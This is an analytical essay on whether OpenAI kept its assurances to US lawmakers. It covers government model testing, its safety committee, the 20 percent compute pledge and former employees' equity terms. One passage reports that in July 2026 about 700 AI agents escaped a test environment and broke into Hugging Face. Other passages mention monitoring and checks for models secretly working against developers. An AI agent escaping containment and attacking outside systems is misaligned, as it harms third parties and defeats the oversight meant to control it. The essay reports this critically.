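- **Cyber.** The American institute gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent, against 35 percent for the best of the older models, and it alone solved three problems in cryptography. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them its own. On those at apprentice level, o1 solved 36 percent and the best older model 46 percent.
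- **Biology.** On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, o1 did about as well as the best older models. It did better with access to specialist software, especially on DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.
- **Software and AI development.** When o1 had to improve other AI models, it scored 48 percent, against 49 for the best older model. On the British institute's software engineering tasks it managed 50 percent, against 67.

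The testers concluded that o1 performed about as well as its predecessors, except in cryptography. They rightly called this conclusion preliminary, because the two institutes' cyber results conflicted and the version they received had trouble using software tools, so they had to adapt their tests. They warned that a version better at using tools might do better on many of the tests. Even so, government staff had examined an OpenAI model before its release and published their findings, which is roughly what the senators had wanted.

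The access has continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that the center had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in effect. OpenAI has described the work as voluntary and useful, citing joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse and tests of whole products for security flaws. In June the company said it would comply with a new executive order on voluntary reviews of models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

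It has become harder for outsiders to learn the test results. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October the institute had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

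An Associated Press story from November 2026, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, reported that the centre had lost staff and had no permanent director. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had abruptly stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

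OpenAI kept this assurance for more than two years. The weakness is now mainly on the government's side. A member of Congress could have found out what federal testers thought of OpenAI's latest model more easily in December 2024 than in November 2026.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee was about two months old and had not finished its first review when Kwon cited it. It has since gained much more authority, at least formally.

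The change came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. OpenAI had to satisfy California and Delaware before it could restructure. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes long negotiations and concessions meant to ensure, among other things, that OpenAI would put safety first.

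Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates from two organisations critical of the restructuring, describes what those concessions gave the committee. The committee is part of the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or even halt a release. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. These terms partly answer Warren and Trahan's question about who could veto a release.

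In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee uses its powers. He said it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony carries more weight than a press statement, but the public still does not know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

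Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI had a far more serious failure when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

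Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier warnings. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The episode also shows that a veto over releases does not contain a model that causes harm while the company is still testing it. The committee's wider authority over model development might cover such cases, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines that authority.

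Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on the nonprofit's and the company's boards when the campaign wrote. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The campaign opposed OpenAI's plans and is not neutral, but it credits the company with complying on some points, including the power to halt releases.

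In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee and the nonprofit's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. This appears to satisfy another of the concessions, which required a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board by late October. His appointment to the committee is also the clearest answer so far to question 8, in which the senators asked whether independent experts would have a place on it.

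In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI made some of that checking possible. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, and can question the researchers responsible. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and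 whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The assessors plan to publish reports. This answers question 7 much more fully than the number of experts who looked at GPT-4o. OpenAI linked the assessments to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House in September and to its earlier work with outside evaluators.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and its nonprofit parent the same day. He had negotiated the committee's powers only a year earlier. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", and that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. OpenAI rejects his framing. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman said that the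 state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports on the attack.

Kwon's assurance about the committee was true but limited, and the committee now has more power than he could have claimed in 2024. Only OpenAI can show whether the committee knew enough to use that power in the summer of 2026.

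### What Grassley, Warren and Trahan received

OpenAI answered the other lawmakers less fully, at least in public. When Grassley sent his letter in early August 2024, his spokeswoman, Clare Slattery, told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested about past and current employment agreements.

The company responded through the press. Bourgeois said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms in May and updated its documents. Altman wrote much the same on X, adding that OpenAI had given up a right to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used. Bourgeois and Altman answered half of Grassley's first request by saying that the agreements had changed, but they did not provide the new wording. They also said nothing about SEC investigations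 or employees' requests to speak to federal authorities.

The deadlines in both letters passed that month. Neither OpenAI nor the lawmakers appear to have published a reply to either letter. OpenAI may have answered privately, as companies often do with congressional staff, but a private answer would not have helped employees who wanted to know their rights.

Some of what Warren and Trahan wanted to know became public through other sources, such as NIST's announcement and the terms of the restructuring, but most of it did not. In September 2026, for example, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

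## Whether the 20 percent computing pledge was kept

Kwon told the senators that OpenAI continued to uphold its computing pledge. Whether he was right depends on what the pledge was, and OpenAI and the senators worded it in four different ways between July 2023 and August 2024. On some readings, OpenAI was already failing to keep the pledge when it closed the Superalignment team, while on others nobody can say until mid-2027 that it has broken it.

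### Four versions of the promise

| Version | A fifth of what? | Over what period? | For what work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 5 July 2023 | "the compute we've secured to date" | Four years | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" |
| The senators' question, 22 July 2024 | "its computing resources" | None given | "research on AI safety" |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | "the computing resources we had secured" | "a multi-year period" | AI safety across the company |
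| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "the computing resources" | None given | "safety efforts across the entire company" |

In the announcement, OpenAI promised safety research a share of a fixed amount of computing power, so the pledge would not cover any more chips the company bought in 2025. But "secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI could already use in July 2023, or it could include capacity the company had contracted for but not yet received. The South China Morning Post described the pledge at the time as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which fits the second meaning at least as well as the first.

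The senators' question omits the cut-off date, as does the headline of the Fortune article they cited, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Even Leike used this shorthand when the team launched, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Kwon's letter restored the limit, but only through the words "had secured", which a reader who did not know the original could easily miss. Bloomberg missed it, or thought it unimportant, and summarised the letter as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman then left the limit out of the post that NDTV reproduced. Taken literally, his post committed OpenAI to far more than Kwon's letter had the day before, but he probably did not mean to enlarge the commitment, since he introduced it with "as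 we said last july". LatestLY reported that OpenAI was committing at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety.

The kind of work the pledge was said to cover also changed. Sutskever and Leike had promised the compute for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They wrote that the new team's work would be "in addition to" OpenAI's existing work on ChatGPT's safety and on problems such as misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. The senators' phrase, "research on AI safety", covers much of that list. Kwon and Altman described the commitment even more broadly, because neither limited it to research. Under their wording, the computing power used by a filter that checks ChatGPT users' questions for harmful requests could count.

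### How much the wording is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these versions are. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year of the pledge and tripled that every year. Over the four years it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or a total of 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year.

If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its first-year capacity, or 20 units, for safety in all four years, it would provide 80 unit-years, which is 2 percent of the total. A fifth of all its capacity over the four years would be 800 unit-years. If "secured" included contracts for later delivery, the amount required would be between those two figures. For instance, if OpenAI had already signed contracts for 300 units in each of the last three years, it would have secured 1,000 unit-years by July 2023, and the pledge would require 200.

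The pledge could also amount to much less than 80 unit-years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the Superalignment team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for the first three years with most of the pledged compute in the fourth. If OpenAI only had to provide a fifth of one year's capacity over the whole period, the pledge would amount to 20 unit-years.

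| Reading of the pledge (illustrative) | Unit-years for safety | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of all capacity in use or under contract by July 2023 | 200 | 5% |
| A fifth of first-year capacity, provided every year | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of first-year capacity, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

The result holds even if capacity only doubles each year. The total would then be 1,500 unit-years, and the fixed 20 units would still make up only about 5 percent. Growth also makes the promise easier to keep late. In the tripling example, 20 units are a fifth of OpenAI's capacity in the first year and less than 1 percent in the fourth. A company that waited until the fourth year would give up very little capacity, but its researchers would have lost three years of experiments.

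### What the Superalignment team received

The six people who told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. So the exit agreements that the senators asked about in their next two questions also made it harder to find out whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

According to these sources, the team had no reserved compute and drew on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between these reviews, OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, extra time on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati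 and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Managers refused the team's requests for more compute, so OpenAI was not simply increasing the supply as the team's work grew. That would have been reasonable, since the team was new, had only about 25 members when it closed, and might not have had experiments big enough to use a fifth of the company's compute. Kahn does not report how much the team asked for, so it is unclear whether it would have reached 20 percent if managers had approved every request.

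The team did get enough computing power to do some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. One source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike's public complaint was milder than the anonymous ones. He wrote only that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources supported him and said the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence inside OpenAI to win the argument over compute. Another source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

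This disagreement makes the central claim somewhat more believable, because the sources were evidently not repeating an agreed story. It also affects how to judge OpenAI. A shortage that began in November could have been a side effect of the board crisis, whereas one that began in the first weeks would suggest that the company never changed its budgeting to match its announcement. However, Kahn published no budget or GPU count, and people who lost an internal fight over resources may exaggerate how badly they were treated.

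His report is good evidence that the team did not receive 20 percent a year, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. Under one of the readings that nobody had ruled out, OpenAI owed the team only 5 percent in its first year, and a team that received that much could still truthfully say it had never come close to 20 percent.

Some former OpenAI staff and directors testified about the company's safety work in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Courthouse News reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams. Her testimony adds to the evidence that OpenAI kept reorganising this work, but the number of teams is not a measure of how much compute their members used before or after a reorganisation.

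The jury did not have to settle that question either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek.

### OpenAI's defence and Stein-Perlman's answer

Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". The 2023 text partly supports him. Sutskever and Leike called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", but they promised the compute for solving the problem of how to control superintelligent systems, and they expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to putting them into use. Compute used by another OpenAI group to study that problem would have counted toward the 20 percent.

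A company can also have good reason to spread its alignment researchers around, since those who work alongside the people building a model can test their ideas on it earlier. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to OpenAI's decision to fold the team into its wider research, though he thought critics reasonably doubted that the new structure would give safety enough priority. If alignment researchers are spread around, counting only the compute of a separate alignment team would miss most of what they use.

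The timetable also supports OpenAI's case. The four years from the announcement run until July 2027, and the company never published a schedule for using the compute. Sutskever and Leike's research plan even gives some reason to expect heavier use towards the end, since building their automated alignment researcher might have needed much less compute than running it at scale.

But that explanation does not fit the first year well, when managers were already refusing the team's requests. If the managers were saving compute for later, they could have told the team when to expect it. Kahn's source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate its share or when most of it would arrive.

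Stein-Perlman at first rejected Kwon's account completely, calling it "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, though he admitted that he had not found a fully explicit quotation from the company. He also thought Kwon had described the amount in almost the most misleading way possible, since many people already confused a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 with a fifth of all of OpenAI's compute.

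He later corrected himself, writing that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He distinguished superintelligence alignment from the work of the post-training team, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training, and from safety work on current or near-term systems. He still thought that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would arrive, even if the literal text allowed the company to wait until 2027. He also thought that the team's shortage was not caused by other safety work needing the chips, but he gave no evidence for that.

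The correction weakens his charge of gaslighting but leaves him with a better argument. Kwon was right that the promise was not only to one team, but he treated "many teams" and "AI safety" as the same thing, which the 2023 text does not support. Many teams could contribute to superintelligence alignment without all their safety work counting as part of it. An engineer who makes ChatGPT less likely to give bad medical advice does useful safety work, but Sutskever and Leike had not asked for a fifth of the compute for that purpose.

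Kwon's assurance that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment was also very hard to disprove. The pledge had no schedule, so OpenAI could explain a low figure in 2024 by saying that the compute would come later. The senators also asked what steps OpenAI was taking, and Kwon named none in his passage on the pledge. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment, so he could avoid that question by saying that it did.

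### The figures that would settle it

OpenAI could resolve most of the dispute by publishing three things.

1. **The base.** How much compute had it secured by 5 July 2023, and did that include capacity it had ordered but not received? Because a chip made in 2026 does more work in an hour than one made in 2023, OpenAI would have to state the amount in a unit that allows for the difference.
2. **The amount used.** How much compute has gone to qualifying work in each year since then? Yearly figures would show whether OpenAI provided it steadily or left most of it until the end, and the figure for the first year would test what Kahn's sources told him.
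3. **The definition.** Which work qualifies? OpenAI would need a rule for computing jobs that serve safety and the product together.

The definition is probably the hardest of these to agree on. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how the company was improving its reward models, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, to better detect and discourage unsafe acts. A training run that uses such a model may make the system both safer and more capable. OpenAI could easily reach 20 percent if it counted the whole run as safety work, but the figure might be tiny if it counted only the extra computing needed for the safety improvements.

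OpenAI made a similar point about its own work when it announced a contribution to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research. It wrote that responsible development needs alignment and safety work "tightly integrated" with the rest. It also wrote that AI laboratories are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs significant compute, because independent researchers often cannot. If so, OpenAI's internal budget largely determines whether that research happens, and outsiders have good reason to want to know how large that budget is.

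The 20 percent figure in the August 2026 post refers to monitoring, not to the compute pledge. OpenAI had expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models after the attack on Hugging Face. It estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run those models rather than to train them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not say what share of its total compute it was monitoring. Without that share, nobody can convert the estimate into a percentage of OpenAI's total compute.

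Even so, the estimate shows how much the definition matters. In the fourth year of the illustrative example, OpenAI has 2,700 units. If it monitored inference that used a tenth of them, the monitoring would take about 54 units, far more than the 20 a year that a fixed pledge would require. If the pledge covers "safety efforts across the entire company", as Altman put it, OpenAI could then meet its annual commitment through monitoring alone, without running any alignment experiments.

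Monitoring would be much harder to count towards the pledge under the 2023 wording. OpenAI's August post lists monitoring, which detects bad behaviour so that staff can respond, as a separate safeguard from alignment, which makes such behaviour less likely. Some research on monitoring could still count towards superintelligence alignment, because the 2023 plan included automated searches for problematic behaviour. But running a finished monitor all day is closer to operating a security system than to doing research.

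OpenAI also wrote in August that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research. While many of its computing jobs were paused, it was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. This gave the work a priority that the Superalignment team apparently lacked when it asked for GPUs. But the post does not give the share of compute that alignment research received, the July 2023 compute total on which the pledge was based, or the amount provided toward the pledge so far.

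The company may have commercial reasons for withholding some of this. Competitors would learn something about how OpenAI trained its models from the size of its computing supply in 2023, and a detailed breakdown might reveal what it was working on. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing only the ratio of compute used for alignment to the July 2023 base. It has also sometimes been willing to publish sensitive data for the sake of safety. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explained that the company had released its models' perplexity over time, despite the competitive sensitivity, to help establish a shared measure of AI progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI called it its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The statement includes no comparable figure for safety compute.

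An outside auditor could check the numbers without publishing all of them. The four organisations that began studying OpenAI from inside in November 2026 have some of the access an audit would need, but OpenAI gave them a different job. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how Apollo's team of six has four months to assess four claims, none of which is about how OpenAI divides its compute.

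## Whether former employees could criticise OpenAI without losing equity

Kahn's sources on the compute shortage stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing equity they had already earned, a reasonable fear given OpenAI's exit papers. OpenAI had withdrawn the harshest terms by the time Kwon replied to the senators, but his reply did not address every way the company could put pressure on former employees who still held equity.

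### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. Employers often ask for one in return for severance pay. OpenAI's agreement also included a lifelong ban on criticising the company and a broad duty of secrecy. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate that duty. Former employees therefore could not warn their old colleagues about it.

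In return, leavers got to keep the vested equity that they already had. Kelsey Piper's second report for Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, shows how the pressure built up:

1. In a separation letter, OpenAI told leavers to sign the release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested "units", the form of equity it then gave employees.
2. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. When one person asked for another week, a representative repeated the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and heard that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".
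3. One person refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and sent new papers warning that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

Most leavers gave in, Vox reported.

Excluding former employees from share sales could hurt them almost as much as cancelling their equity. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI had held only three rounds of tender offers, the first in mid-2021 and the last ending in March 2024. It had no plans to go public and was too expensive for another company to buy, so it could stop former employees from selling by excluding them from tender offers, and still truthfully say that it had not cancelled their equity.

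Former employees already had worse terms for selling their equity than current employees. They typically sold months later, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. Under those limits, a current employee with $6 million of vested equity could sell all of it in one round. A former employee with the same amount would need three rounds, which would take about two years at OpenAI's planned pace of one a year, and would risk the price falling before the last sale.

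OpenAI excluded people who had joined competitors from the official tender offers and arranged separate sales for them. It reasonably explained that the law required it to share the same information with everyone in a tender offer, and that this information had previously included unannounced deals with Microsoft. But the exit papers also limited these separate sales to people who complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", a condition broad enough to exclude critics.

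The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and gave it complete discretion over who could join a tender offer. CNBC found another clause that let OpenAI buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This alarmed people who, on receiving their units, had filed a tax document giving their fair market value as $0. The value at the time of the grant is not obviously the right price for a sale years later, and OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing. But even at a fair price, a former employee forced to sell would have lost any later growth in the units' value.

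Lawyers judged the two main threats differently. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball over the resale of equity, but was far from the only company to do so.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. When he resigned in April 2024, he understood that he had 60 days to sign or lose his vested equity, which TIME valued at about $2 million. A forum user, simeon_c, started an online discussion to ask whether donors might compensate Kokotajlo, who estimated there that the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

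Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than his equity. In a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, he wrote that he had told OpenAI he could not sign the agreement because he did not think the policy was ethical, and that the company accepted his decision. He remained free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had agreed to when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

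Piper reported on 17 May that he had surrendered the equity, while OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's. The two accounts are compatible if the 60 days ran from his departure in April. The period would then have ended no earlier than 31 May, and OpenAI withdrew the threat on 23 May in a message that also covered people who had refused to sign, so he would have kept his units. But he could not have known that when he made his choice, and he had good reason to think it would cost him most of what his family owned.

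### What the executives knew

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first story, Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling it, and said the provision should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon took some of the blame in a message to staff that reached Vox. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

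Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published the names of the people who had signed the documents:

- Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day demand.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive nondisclosure agreement.
- Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. The signature page had three signatures, all of them his.

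Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman did know. The signatures do not quite prove it, because chief executives sign long legal documents they have not read closely, and nobody has published a message in which he discussed the clauses. They do show that he approved powers he later said should not have existed. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter he signed stated the demand in plain language and its whole purpose was to tell departing employees what they had to do. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted the documents.

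Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Altman had said that the company was already correcting its standard exit papers when the story broke, which fits Kwon's timetable. But correcting the papers for employees who left later would not have helped those who had already signed. OpenAI wrote to them only after the story came out, and Kokotajlo concluded that public pressure had forced the change.

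### How OpenAI changed the terms

Altman first invited any former employee who was worried about an old agreement to contact him, and promised to fix it. The offer was weak because former employees had to tell the chief executive personally that they wanted to be free to criticise his company.

Five days later, on 23 May, OpenAI sent former employees a memo without waiting for them to ask. In the memo, which CNBC saw, the company wrote that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce nondisparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which usually stop leavers from recruiting their old colleagues. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would remove nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Piper, who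 had found Altman's apology hollow, called this a huge step forward.

Mowshowitz argued that saying you do not intend to enforce an agreement is very different from revoking it. Later managers might try to use a clause that was still in the contract, though a court could well hold them to the written promise. The Press Herald reported that by 1 August Altman and Bourgeois were using the firmer word "voided", and nobody can enforce a void clause.

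The May memo left unclear whether OpenAI could exclude former employees from tender offers. Later that month a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone "under any circumstances", and if so, which circumstances. OpenAI had not replied when CNBC published its story on 11 June. The company told CNBC that it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed, and that it did not expect this to change.

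CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported on 24 June that OpenAI had gone further the week before, posting new rules in its equity software. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had joined competitors could take part in the official offers. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any clause that forced people to sell at fair market value, and to revise its documents to match.

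Current employees kept one advantage over former employees in that they would sell first if holders offered more equity than investors had agreed to buy. For example, if investors wanted $1 billion of equity, current employees offered $900 million and former employees offered $300 million, former employees could sell only $100 million, a third of what they had offered. This priority made former employees' equity harder to sell, but it applied equally to critics and other former employees.

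According to Kwon, OpenAI's July message to current and former employees again confirmed that the company would not cancel vested equity.

### What Kwon's answer left open

Kwon's assurance about equity cancellation was strong because it applied "regardless of any agreements" that current or former employees had or had not signed. A former employee who trusted the company no longer had to fear the threat Kokotajlo had faced. The table compares this promise with the others OpenAI had made by then.

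| OpenAI's power over former employees | Its position by 31 July 2024 | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel vested equity | It would not, whatever they had signed | Nothing, without breaking its word |
| Force a sale at fair market value | It would not enforce the clause and would revise its documents | Nothing, without breaking its word |
| Exclude them from tender offers | Equal sales limits, with competitors' staff included | Change the policy, or rule someone ineligible |
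| Put current staff first in a crowded offer | It kept this power | Reduce how much leavers could sell |
| Enforce a ban on criticism | It would not, unless the ban was mutual | Enforce mutual agreements |

Kwon could have answered the senators' question about tender offers fairly well by describing the June rules. Instead, he repeated the promise not to cancel equity. His answer did not address exclusion from tender offers, which OpenAI had threatened after someone resisted its earlier threat to cancel equity.

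It is hard to see what OpenAI gained by not answering clearly. Openly excluding a critic from a sale would have caused a scandal after Altman's apology, so OpenAI would have lost little by giving up that power in writing. Kwon may have thought that the equity promise covered the point. But without a clear answer, the June rules were only a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a contract. OpenAI's statement to CNBC had also covered only "eligible" employees, and OpenAI largely decided who was eligible. A former employee with most of their savings in OpenAI units would still have had reason to be careful about criticising the company before the next sale.

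The other gap is the exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the former employee. Bloomberg reported that Kwon kept this exception in his letter. Some former employees may value that promise, particularly if they left after a dispute, and OpenAI had some reason not to cancel an agreement both sides had made. But it could have offered a release to anyone who wanted one.

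OpenAI has not said how many people the exception covers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which implies that some remained bound. They were probably more senior than average, since a junior engineer with a seven-day deadline and no lawyer was unlikely to get a matching promise from the company. If so, the exception may silence some of the people who know most about how OpenAI makes decisions, even if it covers few people.

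Outsiders could not easily find out who these people were, because the agreements had forbidden departing employees to mention them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, published soon after the May memo, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to the "warrant canary", a public statement by a company that it has never received a secret demand for its customers' data. If the company receives one, it removes the statement, and customers can infer what happened. A former OpenAI employee could similarly state publicly that no agreement stops them from criticising the company. But a missing statement proves little, since many people who are free to speak prefer not to draw attention to themselves.

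### The defence that OpenAI never used the power

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. No public case contradicts this, and the company gave up the power to cancel equity within a week of Vox's first story. OpenAI also told CNBC that former staff had been able to sell their equity regardless of what they had signed. If that is accurate, it did not carry out the threat about tender offers either.

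Critics respond that the threat could keep former employees quiet without OpenAI having to carry it out. Most people signed, so the company rarely had reason to cancel their equity. Piper argued that putting life-changing sums at risk is a very effective way to silence former employees. For example, someone with $2 million of vested equity who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing it over a critical post faces an expected loss of $200,000. Few people would pay that much to publish an opinion about their old employer.

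I think the critics had the stronger argument for the years before May 2024. After that, the answer depends on whether former staff believed the company's new promises, and some no longer trusted the company. An employee who resigned in early June wrote in OpenAI's internal chat that his trust in its leaders had been "completely broken". The man who had asked about tender offers wrote that he and others needed more answers before they could feel safe from OpenAI using their equity to retaliate against them.

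### What has happened since

The June rules were first tested by a tender offer in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened its terms after criticism of the earlier rounds. Those potentially able to sell included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, former employees who held senior posts at its rival Anthropic. OpenAI would have excluded them from the official offer six months earlier.

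OpenAI had sometimes let current employees donate equity to charity, which brings tax benefits, but the June rules did not mention former staff. Field reports in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that the company later opened donations to current and former employees after years of complaints.

OpenAI converted its old units into standard equity when it restructured in October 2025, and in January 2026 it began paying staff in restricted stock units, a common form of share award, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). The company's 2024 promises were about the old units and the documents that governed them. Bringing the old threats back in the new paperwork would be a serious breach of faith, and no public case suggests that OpenAI has done so, but outsiders would need to see the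 current award terms and exit papers to be sure.

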